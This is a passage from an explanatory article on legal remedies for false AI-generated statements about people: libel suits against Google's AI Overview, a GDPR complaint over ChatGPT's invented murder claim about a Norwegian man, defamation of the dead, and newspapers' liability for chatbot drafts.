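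The court was also concerned that the publishers would otherwise have nobody to sue, since no other site had made the claims. In the United States, the federal law Section 230 generally protects websites from liability for what other people post, so it usually covers a search engine that links to a false obituary. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh explains in the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026) why it doesn't cover text that a company's own AI generates. Google's legal position would therefore be different for a false sentence on a linked page than for the same sentence in its AI summary.

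Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, may have a stronger case than Walters because it claims specific losses. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that the company's sales staff noticed cancelled contracts in late 2024, and that former customers said they had read on Google that the state's attorney general had sued the company. The attorney general had never sued it. According to the Mealey's report *Google Removes Defamation Action Targeting AI Overview* (2025), the overview allegedly added Wolf River to a real case against several other solar companies.

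A company suing Google for libel over a false AI summary lost a $150,000 contract when a customer cancelled, even after the chief executive explained that the summary was false, according to the complaint quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026). The company put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million. It appears not to be a public figure, so it probably won't have to prove actual malice. The January 2026 ruling concerned only which court should hear the case. Google had missed a 30-day deadline for moving it to federal court.

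Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, asked ChatGPT who he was. It described him as a convicted murderer who had killed two of his sons and tried to kill a third. The story was false, but his home town and the number and sex of his children were right. In March 2025, the privacy group noyb complained on his behalf to Norway's data-protection authority, arguing that OpenAI had broken the European rule that personal data must be accurate.

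Under that rule, Holmen doesn't need to show that anyone believed the story or that he lost money. Noyb argues that a small warning about possible mistakes can't make false personal data lawful. By the time of the complaint, ChatGPT could search the web and no longer described Holmen as a murderer. Noyb still wanted the regulator to order OpenAI to delete the false output and adjust the model. Doing so would be harder than correcting a database, because a model has no single entry for Holmen to edit.

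### When the person is dead

If a summary published after Ruth Calloway's death falsely attributed a stranger's convictions to her, her daughter generally could not sue for defamation on her behalf. Common-law countries, including England, Canada and the United States, treat reputation as belonging to a living person. In England, even a defamation claim already under way normally ends when the claimant dies. The bar on suing for the dead protects biographers and historians from descendants who dislike the truth, but it also protects people who invent details about someone who has just died, such as the cause of death.

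A relative can sue if the text defames the relative too. For example, a page that falsely accused Calloway's son of stealing her savings would damage his own reputation. But falsely reporting that a living person has died usually isn't defamatory. A New York court rejected such a claim against the *New York Times* in 1912, reasoning that dying is not disgraceful.

A few places make exceptions for the dead. Rhode Island allows a claim over a defamatory obituary, or a similar account, that a newspaper or broadcaster publishes within three months of the death. It isn't clear that this would cover a search summary. In Germany, disparaging the memory of a dead person can be a crime, and close relatives can ask a court to stop serious distortions of the person's life.

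Bereaved families mostly can't use the European data-protection regulation as Holmen did, because it doesn't cover dead people. Countries can add their own rules, and Denmark extends protection for ten years after death.

Copyright is sometimes more useful. The family may own the wording of its notice and the photograph beside it, and can ask a website's host or a search engine to remove copies. In 2019, Canada's Federal Court ordered a company called Afterlife to pay 20 million Canadian dollars for copying obituaries and photographs. But copyright doesn't protect facts, so a page that a chatbot has thoroughly reworded is harder to challenge. The family's strongest claim may then be over the photograph. Getting money from an anonymous operator in another country is also difficult.

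### What the publisher remains responsible for

A newspaper that prints a chatbot's draft publishes the text as its own. In common-law countries, someone who repeats a defamatory statement is generally as liable as the person who first made it, so adding "according to ChatGPT" doesn't transfer responsibility to OpenAI.

The warnings that helped OpenAI against Walters could count against a newspaper. Riehl read them, checked the accusation, and did not publish it. If he had published it, readers would have seen it in a journalist's article without ChatGPT's warnings, and Walters could have asked why someone who knew that the software invented things had not checked. An editor who had traced the claim to a court document would have a much better answer.

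An obituary's legal risk comes mainly from its statements about living people. If the draft of Helen Marsh's obituary had attributed a conviction to her son David that belonged to another man with the same name, David could sue. Falsely crediting Helen with an award would probably break no law, but the newspaper would still owe her daughter Susan a correction, since its readers trusted it to get Helen's life right.

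To correct the award, the newspaper should change the online text and add a dated note explaining the mistake. It should then send the corrected version to the funeral home and any site that copied the old one, and ask search engines to refresh their stored copies. If a search summary still includes the award, the editor should report it and keep a screenshot with the date and the exact search.
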